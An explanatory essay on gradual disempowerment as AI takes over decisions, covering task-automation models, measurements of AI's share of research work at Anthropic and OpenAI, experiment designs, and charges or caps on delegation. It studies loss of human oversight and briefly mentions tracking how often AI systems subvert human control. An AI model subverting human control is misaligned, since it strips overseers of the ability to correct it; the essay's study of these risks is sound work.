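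In Jones and Tonetti's projections, the split of income between capital and workers depends heavily on whether the last few tasks can be automated. If 3% of tasks can never be automated, capital's share eventually falls to zero. If machines can do every task within a finite time, it rises to 100%. In an intermediate case, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, capital's share stays near 37%.

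When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines improve at their historical rate, economic growth in these three futures is indistinguishable for about 75 years. If all machines instead improve as fast as those in the computer industry, the futures diverge well before 2060. Growth could therefore look reassuring for decades while people still couldn't tell from it whether workers' bargaining power will last.

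High wages could be misleading too. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) finds that, near full automation, total labour income and the number of human jobs shrink at the same rate, while pay in the remaining jobs may stay high or even rise. Suppose each job consists of ten tasks and survives unless machines can do all ten. If the tasks machines can do are distributed randomly across jobs, 65% of jobs survive when machines can do 90% of tasks, but fewer than 10% survive at 99%. Average pay among people with jobs would not reflect most of that loss.

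### How well income measures influence

Labour's share of income can understate workers' power if they act together. In the example with ρ at −1, labour's share is 1% at 99% automation, but output would fall to zero if every worker went on strike, because nobody would do the last 1% of tasks. Pay reflects what a firm would lose if one more worker left. Adding up these marginal losses doesn't give what the economy would lose if everyone left, just as adding up marginal delays on a road doesn't give the total delay. But such a strike would be hard to organise, and employers would have a strong reason to automate those last tasks beforehand.

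A fall in income from work can also overstate what people could lose, because they have other sources of influence. If every household owned an equal share of the machines, labour's share of income could fall from 99% to 1% without making any household poorer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership, redistribution or a basic income could keep people wealthy, but they call this outcome relative disempowerment because AI systems would still make a growing proportion of economic decisions.

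Votes and laws don't depend directly on work either. Retired people earn little from work, yet governments are often reluctant to cut their pensions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so a government with a large income from sources other than taxes can still answer to its citizens. These examples are only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway still taxes its people heavily. No country has yet tested whether democratic institutions would survive if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

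Another problem is that a share of tasks or decisions ignores differences in their importance. Jones and Tonetti's theory weights some tasks more than others, but their measured automation shares count each task equally. A measure of AI's share of decisions could likewise count a parking fine the same as the choice of a police chief.

Suppose a city has 1,000 decisions to delegate. Setting the budget carries half of the citizens' influence, and the other 999 decisions share the rest equally. If the city delegates the budget first, citizens lose 50 percentage points of influence at that step and about 0.05 at each later one. If it delegates the budget last, they lose about 0.05 points at each of the first 999 steps and 50 at the last. The order changes when most of the harm occurs, but not the total.

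A few early transfers of high authority could do more damage than thousands of later ones, even while AI makes only a tiny share of decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki accordingly describe the transfer of "consequential authority" as the first step towards disempowerment. For a government, this might mean control of its budget, its security forces or the rules for changing its other rules. A city that delegated all decisions about parking fines but kept those powers could take the decisions back.

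### When losses in one domain weaken the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, politics and culture can spread a loss of human influence as easily as they can limit it. If workers lost economic power, voters could tax AI companies and share the proceeds. But firms that profit from AI could also use their wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. A state could use AI to shape what its citizens read and believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against it. Changes in culture could in turn make people more willing to hand work and decisions to AI.

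Kulveit and colleagues also warn that fixing one problem can worsen another. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages, but citizens who once funded the state would then depend on it, so the state would gain leverage over them. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains more control over what they see. Both policies could still be worthwhile, but they would work only as long as citizens could control the government.

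A simple calculation shows when this reinforcement would make later losses worse than earlier ones. Suppose each point of influence lost in one domain leads to a further loss of f points elsewhere, which leads to another f² points, and so on. If f is less than 1, the total loss is

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f)

If f stays at 0.3, each point lost becomes 1.43 points in total, and the harm still rises in a straight line. The harm becomes convex only if the links strengthen as people lose influence. If f rises to 0.8, the next point lost becomes 5 points in total. If f reaches 1 or more, a small loss keeps growing until something stops it. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect f to be positive, but do not estimate its size or show how it would change.

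Resistance would make f negative. If each point lost led people to win back 0.3 points, and each reaction provoked a similar counter-reaction, the total loss for each point initially lost would be 1/1.3, or 0.77 points. Jedlička's main complaint is that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance. Jedlička's examples include English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI when they went on strike in 2023. Jedlička also argues that the professionals whose jobs AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers were.

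Countries would probably respond differently too. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could both slow or redirect the spread of AI, which makes a uniform worldwide decline in bargaining power less likely. But party control might protect jobs without giving citizens any more influence, so slowing the spread of AI doesn't always reduce the loss of bargaining power.

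The historical examples show that people resist, but not that their resistance succeeds. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI's spread. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies might also organise to defend those companies.

Workers might also resist automation too late. In the task model, pay keeps rising until machines do about 90% of tasks, so many workers might see little reason to resist until their share of income is already falling fast. Jedlička notes that early technical and legal choices can become hard to reverse. Workers who waited for their pay to fall might then have to undo decisions they could have blocked more easily when employers still needed their labor.

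## Estimating the AI share of decisions and the slope of the harm

Acting before harm starts to rise steeply requires knowing roughly where society is on the curve. This means estimating the present AI share of decisions, the total harm so far, and the slope, or marginal harm. AI companies have started to publish rough figures for the share of their own research that AI does, but nobody has a good estimate of any of the three quantities for society as a whole.

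### One point, two slopes

The AI share and the harm so far fix a point on a graph, but many curves pass through any point. Suppose the share is 25% and the harm so far is 10 on some agreed scale. With s as the share written as a fraction, both of these curves fit:

concave: D(s) = 20√s

convex: D(s) = 160s²

| AI share | Harm, concave curve | Harm, convex curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 10 |
| 26% | 10.2 | 10.8 |
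| 35% | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 14.1 | 40 |

Average harm is 0.4 per percentage point on both curves, but the next point adds about 0.2 on one and 0.8 on the other. Researchers have to measure harm at a second share to tell the curves apart. If each measurement is typically off by 1, the difference between two measurements is typically off by about 1.4, which is too much for a comparison of 25% with 26% to be useful. Comparing 25% with 35% would work, because the curves are nearly 8 apart at 35%. However, this comparison gives the average slope over ten points rather than the slope at 25%. On the convex curve, the average is 0.96 per point and the slope at 25% is 0.80.

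One way to get a second measurement is to wait for the share to rise, but the curve may shift in the meantime. Suppose the share goes from 20% to 25% in a year and harm goes from 9 to 10. The slope appears to be 0.2 per percentage point. If better models also reduced harm by 2 at any given share, the extra delegation added 3, and the true slope is 0.6.

The same difficulty affects research on whether AI speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside study of one company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results on clearly defined tasks were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of this. But the study had no comparison group,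 and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The study also measured the speed of progress rather than harm.

### The AI share inside two AI companies

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, contains the most direct estimate of an AI share. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the ratings come partly from Claude itself.

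The index weights tasks by human working time, so it measures work more than decisions. A week of routine debugging counts for far more than an hour choosing which model to train next. People also help make decisions in much of the work that Claude leads. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) gives success rates for tasks handed to AI agents, not the AI share of decisions. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

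These success rates cover only delegated tasks. If researchers delegate half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents complete 23% of all such tasks unaided, and the figure falls below 5% if researchers delegate a tenth. The mix of tasks also changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

The choice of unit can greatly change the estimated AI share, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That means agents did about 76% of the work by hours. Yet high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what they produced, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. OpenAI would therefore be far along the harm curve if measured by hours, but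 near the start if measured only by strategic decisions.

Small changes in how people work can also make delegation harder to undo. OpenAI says several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions to work on improving other systems. That is probably a good use of the team's time, but if the agents became unavailable, researchers would have one fewer place to get help.

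### Usage outside the laboratories

Anthropic also classifies conversations with Claude as automated or augmented use. In automated use, a person hands over a whole task with little further involvement. In augmented use, the person and Claude work on the task together, for example by revising a draft or checking an argument. Anthropic (2026) produces such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts.

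*Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), a summary of these reports, shows no steady trend in automated use on Claude.ai, the chat service. Its share of conversations was 41% in January 2025, 49% in August and 45% in November, when joint work was again more common than automated use, at 52%. Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate more, and in September 2025 Anthropic reported automated patterns in 77% of those uses.

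Both percentages leave out the decisions people make without Claude, so neither measures the AI share of society's decisions. If the number of conversations doubled and the split stayed the same, people would be delegating about twice as much to Claude, but the published percentages would not change. The data are also becoming less complete. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

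Two other studies come closer to counting decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 programming sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users with more expertise got more work out of Claude per instruction, so heavy delegation doesn't always mean the person has lost control. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a study of roughly 250,000 conversations, in more than half of which people delegated consequential tasks. This is some evidence that people don't delegate only trivial things first.

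One of the clearest figures from finance comes from Upstart, an American company whose AI assesses consumer borrowers for banks. It reported that 91% of the loans made through its platform in the last quarter of 2024 were fully automated. This figure excludes refusals, which would cause much of the harm to applicants.

Governments tend to count AI systems rather than the decisions delegated to them. The 2024 US federal inventory, as first published that December, listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, 227 of which agencies classed as affecting people's rights or safety. A listed use might involve a million decisions a year or none, so the inventory can't be used to calculate the AI share of decisions.

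| Measure | Date | Figure | What it counts | Could a person still reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research led by Claude at Anthropic | August 2026 | 26% | Tasks, weighted by working time | Usually, before deployment |
| Delegated 2–4 hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided | October 2026 | 46% | Tasks | Usually, before others build on the result |
| Automated use on Claude.ai | November 2025 | 45% | Conversations | Yes, by ignoring the answer |
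| Automated use by businesses | September 2025 report | 77% | Uses of the software connection | Only if someone checks before the firm acts |
| Fully automated loans at Upstart | Late 2024 | 91% | Loans made | Hard once the borrower has the money |

The last column is an inference from how people use each system. None of these percentages separates easily reversible decisions from irreversible ones.

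### Comparing offices that adopt at different times

Researchers can estimate the slope only if the AI share changes for reasons unrelated to anything else that affects harm. Traffic researchers could use the predictable daily rush hour. Delegation to AI has no comparable pattern, so researchers have to find or create the variation.

Suppose a benefits agency introduces AI at some of its offices a year before the others. Researchers could then calculate

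slope ≈ (change in harm at adopting offices − change at waiting offices) ÷ (change in AI share at adopting offices − change at waiting offices)

If wrongful refusals rise from 40 to 46 per 1,000 claims at the adopting offices and from 40 to 42 at the waiting offices, AI added 4 per 1,000. If the AI share rose by 10 percentage points at the adopting offices and stayed the same at the waiting offices, the slope is 0.4 refusals per 1,000 claims for each point. Subtracting the change at the waiting offices removes anything that affected both groups, such as a new benefits law.

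Finding out whether harm is convex takes at least two estimates of its slope, for instance one from offices whose AI share of decisions rises from 10% to 20% and another from offices where it rises from 60% to 70%. The two groups of offices must be similar in other ways, which is doubtful if the keenest managers adopt AI first. Offices that adopted earlier also make a poor comparison group if their own harm is still growing.

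The best-known study of this type is *Generative AI at Work*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 customer-support workers as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could ignore. Workers with the assistant solved about 15% more problems per hour, and the least experienced gained the most. The study is good evidence of the benefit of getting the assistant, but it only compares work with and without it and doesn't measure harm at several levels of delegation.

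### Random limits on delegation

An agency could randomly assign towns different limits on the share of benefit claims that AI decides, such as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If wrongful refusals were 40 per 1,000 claims with no AI, 42 at 25% and 48 at 50%, the slope would be three times as steep between 25% and 50% as between 0% and 25%.

Labour economists have already used this design for another purpose. Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied job-search help for young graduates in 235 local labour markets in France. In each market, they randomly set the share of eligible people offered help at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Those who got help were more likely to find stable work, but part of their gain came at the expense of graduates who got no help. A trial comparing the two groups within one town would have counted that displacement as a benefit.

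The same approach could reveal the part of marginal harm that falls on other decisions. Officials in the towns with a 75% limit would still decide some claims. If those claims went worse than similar ones in towns with a 25% limit, perhaps because the officials were out of practice or had nobody to consult, the difference would be the effect of other people's delegation. This effect corresponds to the delay that one driver imposes on everyone else.

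Limits only work as an experiment if people can't get around them, and a case at OpenAI suggests that they often can. In August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on work with its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the fall. This wasn't a randomised trial, and it concerned computing power rather than decisions. But suppose staff responded to a limit on one AI system by moving 85% of the blocked decisions to another system that did equal harm. A researcher who divided the change in harm by the number of blocked decisions would get only 15% of the true slope. The trial would have to record decisions by all AI systems, including those staff use on their own phones.

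### Taking the AI away

Some harm appears only when the AI stops working. To measure it, researchers could withdraw AI for a week from offices that had delegated 20%, 50% or 80% of their decisions, then compare errors and delays. The lottery that sets the limits could also assign these shares beforehand. Otherwise, the offices that delegated most might do worse because they were already weaker.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond came close to this by studying outages of the assistant's software. During outages, workers who had already used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, and the improvement was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. In this case, more past use was associated with greater skill. The colonoscopy studies in Poland and Norway also compared unaided work before and after AI, but their results differed in direction.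 In all three studies, people still did the job themselves with AI advice, so the results reveal little about what happens after an office has delegated a decision entirely.

Withdrawing AI measures how harm changes as AI's share of decisions falls, which may differ from how it changes as the share rises, just as Lake Veluwe's recovery did not retrace its decline. A week's withdrawal would also be too short to show the recovery that retraining could bring over a year. It would therefore overstate the lasting harm from delegation, but understate the burden of living with that harm if retraining never happened.

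Experiments are least able to measure the slope that matters most for gradual disempowerment. Even a perfect set of trials would miss some of the harm that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because all the offices in a country share a parliament, a tax system and a press. If automation weakened citizens' influence over those, towns with high and low limits would be harmed alike, so comparing them would not reveal the harm. Comparing whole countries avoids this problem, but there are few of them, they differ in many ways, and no government would let researchers set its AI share by lottery.

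### Indicators of lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues treat this as an open research problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises their research priorities as distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measuring which interventions work.

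Usage data don't yet establish even the AI share of decisions. Someone who has Claude translate a whole contract counts as automating, though they still decide whether to sign it. Someone who discusses with Claude which employee to dismiss, and ends up following Claude's view, counts as working jointly.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a threshold in the ability of human institutions to challenge AI decisions, below which rebuilding that ability would take more resources than institutions are willing to commit. The simulated institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as better ways to contest decisions. These timelines are weak evidence about real governments, because Sahoo assumes the threshold rather than estimating it from actual institutions. Sahoo also doesn't say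 what AI share of decisions the threshold would correspond to.

In their original 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues suggested measures to track for the economy, culture and government. The economic measures include AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and other capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. The cultural measures include the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates, and the government measures include how complex laws have become and how large a part AI plays in making policy. In 2026, other researchers proposed tracking how AI companies divide research spending between capital and labour, and how often AI systems subvert human control. Anthropic's September measurements cover both how much work its agents do and how well people oversee them.

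Most of these indicators track the AI share or something close to it, so they would help show how far delegation has gone but not whether people could still overrule the AI. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that methods similar to time-series forecasting or long-running studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects. To do so, these methods would need a direct measure of what people can still change.

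The rate at which officials overrule AI is hard to interpret. It could fall because the AI has improved or because officials have stopped checking its decisions. Overrulings may also be very rare but matter enormously. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Counting how often officers rejected the system's warnings would have been little help in judging whether one of them could do so that night.

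Regular drills would be more informative. Each year, an agency could pick a few hundred automated decisions at random, have officials redo them without AI, and try to put the officials' answers into effect where they differed from the AI's. It would record how long this took, how often the officials were right, and how often the outcome changed. If agencies with different AI shares ran the same drill for several years, researchers could see whether the ability to reverse decisions fell steadily as the share rose or started to fall faster.

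## Charging for one more decision

If researchers could measure the harm from one more delegated decision, a government could charge for it. Arthur Pigou argued for such charges, now called Pigouvian taxes, in the same 1920 book as his two roads example. Under Pigou's rule, the charge should equal the marginal harm at the quantity society would choose if it counted everyone's costs and benefits. If the people deciding already bear some of the harm, the charge should cover only the harm to others.

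### Marginal harm at which quantity?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that total harm is x², where x is the AI share of decisions, and that the harm falls entirely on people other than the one delegating. People delegate the most useful decisions first, so the next delegation is worth 0.9 − x to the person making it, in the same units as the harm. With no charge, people delegate until the next decision is worth nothing to them, at a share of 0.9. The best share for society is 0.3, where the next delegation is worth 0.6 to the person making it and does 0.6 of harm to others.

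| How the government sets the charge | Charge | Resulting AI share | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 0.90 | −0.405 |
| Marginal harm at the uncharged share | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average harm | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.101 |
| Marginal harm at the best share | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.135 |

Charging average harm leaves the AI share 50% larger than it should be and loses a quarter of the possible gain. Charging the marginal harm at today's share is worse, because that charge, 1.8, is more than any delegation is worth, so people stop delegating altogether.

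A government that reset the charge each year to the previous year's marginal harm wouldn't find the right level either. Starting from a share of 0.4, it would charge 0.8 and the share would drop to 0.1. It would then charge 0.2, and the share would jump to 0.7. To settle at a share of 0.3, it would have to move the charge only part of the way toward the previous year's marginal harm each time.

A charge equal to average harm is too low here because harm is convex. If harm were concave, the charge would be too high, and the government would also have to compare totals, as in the example of the laundry and the power station.

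Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, also recommend setting a corrective tax close to marginal external cost. They add that this cost is often unknown and varies from place to place, so a single approximate rate may be the best a government can do.

### Why the charge collects twice the harm

At the best share, the charge raises 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, twice the total harm of 0.09. The same ratio holds for any quadratic harm kx², because its slope is 2kx and charging that on each of x units raises 2kx². If harm grows as xⁿ, the charge raises n times the total harm.

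If any one person stopped delegating, harm would fall at a rate of 0.6 per unit, half of it from that person's own decisions and half because everyone else's decisions would do less damage. A charge of 0.6 per unit therefore gives each person the right incentive to stop or continue, even though people may seem to be paying for the same harm twice. The total they pay doesn't need to match the total harm, because the money is a transfer that the government can return.

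If the government returns the money as equal payments to every citizen, the incentive to limit delegation stays intact. If it refunded half of the charge on each delegation, the effective charge would be 0.3, people would delegate 60% of decisions, and the harm would equal the benefit. A safer way to collect only 0.09 is to exempt a fixed amount of delegation, 0.15 in total, and charge the full 0.6 on the rest.

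When harm is concave, the correct charge raises too little to compensate everyone. With n at 0.5, the revenue equals half of the total harm. Faivre and Cen point out that even when there is enough money, it won't automatically reach the people harmed unless the law reserves it for them.

### Pricing a large change

A charge based on marginal harm is right only for a small change. If total harm is x², where x is the share of decisions delegated to AI, raising that share from 0.3 to 0.5 raises harm from 0.09 to 0.25, an increase of 0.16. Multiplying the 0.2 rise in share by the starting marginal harm, 0.6, gives only 0.12, and multiplying it by the starting average harm, 0.3, gives 0.06. In general, raising the share by Δ adds 2xΔ + Δ² to total harm, and an estimate based on the starting marginal harm omits the Δ².

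A large change can escape notice if many organisations each make a small part of it. Suppose twenty agencies each plan to raise the national AI share by one percentage point, and each assesses its own plan as if the others were doing nothing. Each correctly finds that its plan alone would add 0.0061 to total harm. These estimates sum to 0.122, but the plans together add 0.16. The difference, about a quarter of the actual increase, is harm that the plans cause only in combination, so somebody has to assess the whole programme.

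The US Department of Energy's *Social Cost of Carbon for Regulatory Impact Analysis Under Executive Order 12866* reproduces the 2010 rules that a group of federal agencies wrote for using the social cost of carbon. The rules restrict the figure to regulations with small effects on cumulative global emissions, for which marginal damage stays roughly constant. The agencies thought this covered most federal regulations, but left open whether the figure was suitable for larger policies.

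The error is negligible for most rules but not for a global target. By Dietz and Venmans's estimate of warming per tonne, a policy that avoids a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide prevents about 0.0005°C of warming, which hardly changes the slope of the damage curve. Avoiding 1,000 billion tonnes would prevent 0.48°C. If damage rises with the square of warming and the world would otherwise reach 2°C, the marginal figure at 2°C overstates the benefit of that larger cut by about 14%. When harm is convex, the starting slope understates the harm from a large increase and overstates the benefit of a large cut.

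Large projects can also change how much an extra dollar is worth to people. Dietz and Hepburn (2013) study this second source of error in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*. Standard appraisal discounts a project's costs and benefits using a forecast of economic growth, but a big enough project changes that growth. In a simple case where a dollar's value to people halves as their consumption doubles, a one-off gain of 10% of consumption is worth about 5% less than the standard method's estimate.

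Dietz and Hepburn tested the problem on a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million for two centuries, using Nordhaus's DICE model. When they assumed that an extra dollar loses value fairly slowly as people get richer, standard appraisal undervalued the plan by $25 trillion, about 30% of its true value. Under a more common assumption, the plan was slightly worthwhile, but two of the three standard calculations showed a loss. They caution against relying on such small net benefits.

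The other example is the Nam Theun II dam in Laos, which cost about a tenth of the country's annual consumption to build. Standard appraisal could get the sign wrong here too, but only if the value of an extra dollar fell very quickly as income rose. Neither result depends on the shape of the harm curve, so an appraisal of a large delegation programme could contain both errors.

### One rule followed by every copy

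A widely used AI model may run as millions of copies, and a change by its developer can affect all of them at once. Suppose an update makes the model approve routine insurance claims without asking an employee. The harm from one more unreviewed claim may be tiny, but the relevant figure for the developer is the harm from all the decisions the update changes, calculated together. This is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding about any actual model.

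A flat charge per decision works badly for such a block. If the update moves the AI share from 0.3 to 0.5, it adds 0.16 of harm. Charging the starting rate of 0.6 collects 0.12, and charging the final rate of 1.0 collects 0.20. To give the developer the right incentive, the charge has to rise along the curve, so that it equals the marginal harm at each point of the increase.

The block is often smaller than the model's total use, because some customers will switch the new behaviour off and others were already approving claims without looking at them. An insurer deciding whether to use the model for a few hundred claims can still reasonably use marginal harm. The developer and the insurer can therefore need different figures for the same claims.

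### A charge or a cap?

A government could also limit the AI share directly. If it knew everything, a cap of 0.3 and a charge of 0.6 would have the same result in the first example. Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that they differ when the government is unsure how much people gain from the activity. Let c be the slope of the marginal cost of cutting back, d the slope of marginal harm, and σ² the variance of the government's error about the marginal benefit of delegating. Rewritten for a harmful activity, Weitzman's formula is

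advantage of a charge over a cap = σ²(c − d)/(2c²)

The charge is better when c is larger than d, and the cap is better when d is larger. The formula assumes that both slopes are constant and that the government can't adjust its policy once it learns the truth.

To see why, suppose delegation turns out to be more useful than the government expected, so the next decision is worth 1.2 − x instead of 0.9 − x. The table compares the convex harm x² with a linear harm of 0.6x. In both cases, the government had already set either a cap of 0.3 or a charge of 0.6.

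| Total harm | Best share now | Share under the cap | Loss under the cap | Share under the charge | Loss under the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.060 |
| 0.6x | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.6 | 0 |

Under the charge, people respond to the good news by doubling the share of decisions they delegate to AI. That is right if the next decision still causes harm of 0.6, but if harm is convex, the next decision now causes harm of 1.2 and doubling is too much. The cap keeps the share too low in both cases, but the mistake is smaller when harm is convex.

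In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm doesn't favour either a cap or a charge, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about benefits. If marginal harm is higher than the government thought, both policies lead to the same share, which is too high.

A charge that rises with the AI share would do better than either fixed policy. If the rate were always 2x, where x is the AI share, people would delegate until the benefit of one more decision, 1.2 − x, equalled the charge, and would stop at the best share, 0.4. The government wouldn't need to know how useful delegation was, but it would need to know the harm curve and measure the AI share often enough to keep the rate up to date. Nobody can yet do that for society as a whole. A cap avoids the changing rate but still requires counting decisions and agreeing on what one decision is.

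Both policies are easier to apply within one domain. A benefits agency could count its decisions and limit the share made by AI, or charge its offices more for each delegation as the agency's total rose. If the danger is that officials lose the ability to take over when the system fails, and that ability drops sharply once AI makes more than a known share of decisions, a cap just below that share makes sense.

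A threshold is a weaker argument for a cap when its location is unknown. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, expected marginal harm is flat at the outset, which favours a charge under Weitzman's formula. The argument for a cap gets stronger if each safe step makes the next look more dangerous.

### Do marginal prices suit gases that last for centuries?

In *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017), the engineer Granger Morgan, Hadi Dowlatabadi and their co-authors say they think marginal pricing is wrong for carbon dioxide. They note that ordinary air pollutants disappear within hours or days once emissions stop, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. By the time its worst effects appear, stopping emissions will not reverse them. Many of these effects also aren't marginal. A whole ecosystem may vanish, or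 people may have to leave an island for good, and money may never make up for the loss.

They also distrust the numbers. In the 1990s, Morgan and Dowlatabadi built one of the first models combining climate and economics, and found that it could produce almost any outcome once they included uncertainty about its structure. The article recommends choosing a limit on warming and then working out the cost per tonne of staying within it. On Weitzman's question, Morgan and colleagues prefer a cap because they believe marginal damage rises steeply and the cost of cutting emissions does not.

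The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, took the opposite view in early 2017. They endorsed the method behind the social cost of carbon and recommended building a better model. Their recommendation answers the complaint about existing models only if a better model is possible.

A stronger reply to the point about long life is that even a tonne that warms the planet for centuries is a small addition to the total, and its cost can include the damage in each of those years. The world emits roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, enough to raise the temperature by about 0.02°C. At 1.5°C of warming, if damage is quadratic in temperature, a year's emissions increase marginal damage by only about 1.3%. Marginal damage is thus almost flat within any one year, and Weitzman's formula favours a charge. Richard Newell and William Pizer made this argument in *Regulating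 stock externalities under uncertainty* (2003) and concluded that charges would do much better than caps for climate change.

The reply works for this year's emissions but not for the century's total, which is a large block. For the long-run goal, Morgan and colleagues have a good case for choosing a limit, especially if the climate has thresholds. A government can choose a limit on warming and adjust an annual charge to meet it. Choosing that limit is still a hard judgement that depends on the same poorly known damage.

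Some of the harm from delegation may build up in a similar way, for example as institutions lose staff who know how to do the work. If each year's delegations add little to that loss, a charge can work well even though the harm lasts. But delegation can spread much faster than carbon dioxide accumulates. Anthropic estimates that the share of its research and development led by Claude rose to about a quarter within six months. At that speed, a domain can move far along its harm curve in a single year, and a charge set a few months earlier could be far too low.

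### When adoption may be impossible to undo

Irreversible harm can also make waiting worthwhile, even if adopting a technology now would do more good than harm on average. Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years, but has a 20% chance of causing a permanent loss of 400. Adopting it now has an expected value of 100 − 80, or 20. If a year of testing would reveal whether the system is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 90, or 72, because society would adopt it only if it were safe.

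A firm that had to pay 80 to adopt now, but expected to pay nothing once tests showed the system was safe, would also choose to wait. A firm that feared losing customers to a faster rival might adopt now anyway, so the charge might have to be higher in the early years. The example also assumes that the system can be tested without widespread use, which is doubtful for harms that appear only at a high AI share.

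Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analyse a choice like this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology makes many sectors more productive but may turn out to be dangerous, and some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy is usually to adopt slowly at first and faster later, as a safe record makes disaster seem less likely.

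If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to how productive the technology is, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Better AI increases both the gains from using it and the losses society could suffer while unable to switch back. Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt too quickly. A single rule for all sectors helps but generally isn't enough, because the balance of benefit and danger differs between sectors.

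A country that followed this advice might set a high charge for each delated decision at first and lower it as evidence of safety accumulated, even while the AI share rose. If society already knew that the harm was convex, the charge would rise with the share. A government might therefore have reasons both to raise and to lower the charge, and how it changed over time would depend on how much the government still expected to learn.

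### Proposals to tax or cap AI in 2026

American politicians and researchers made many proposals in 2026, but most of the proposals concern jobs, revenue and electricity. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation without recommending any one of them. The clearest example of a rate that changes with conditions is in the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), a bill that Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 6 August.

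*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill under which large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. Those rates would apply while unemployment was at or below 5% and would increase if it rose above that. Rep. Greg Casar writes in The American Prospect that the aims are to slow job losses and pay for a jobs programme. According to his office, a company that cuts its workforce costs by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax itself.

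Unemployment is a rough guide to marginal harm. A recession that AI didn't cause would raise the tax, while AI could weaken workers' bargaining power without putting many out of work. Tying the tax to unemployment makes more sense as a way to raise money when more people need jobs, which is how Casar's office describes it.

Tokens are also a poor measure of how much a decision matters. Suppose a model uses 2,000 tokens to reject a mortgage application, at a price of $10 per million tokens. The tokens cost two cents, and the tax on them is 0.04 cents. A long bedtime story would be taxed more because it uses more tokens, even though it matters less. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on tokens sold to customers doesn't cover the training of new models, and that a tax on outside AI services could encourage firms to build their own systems.

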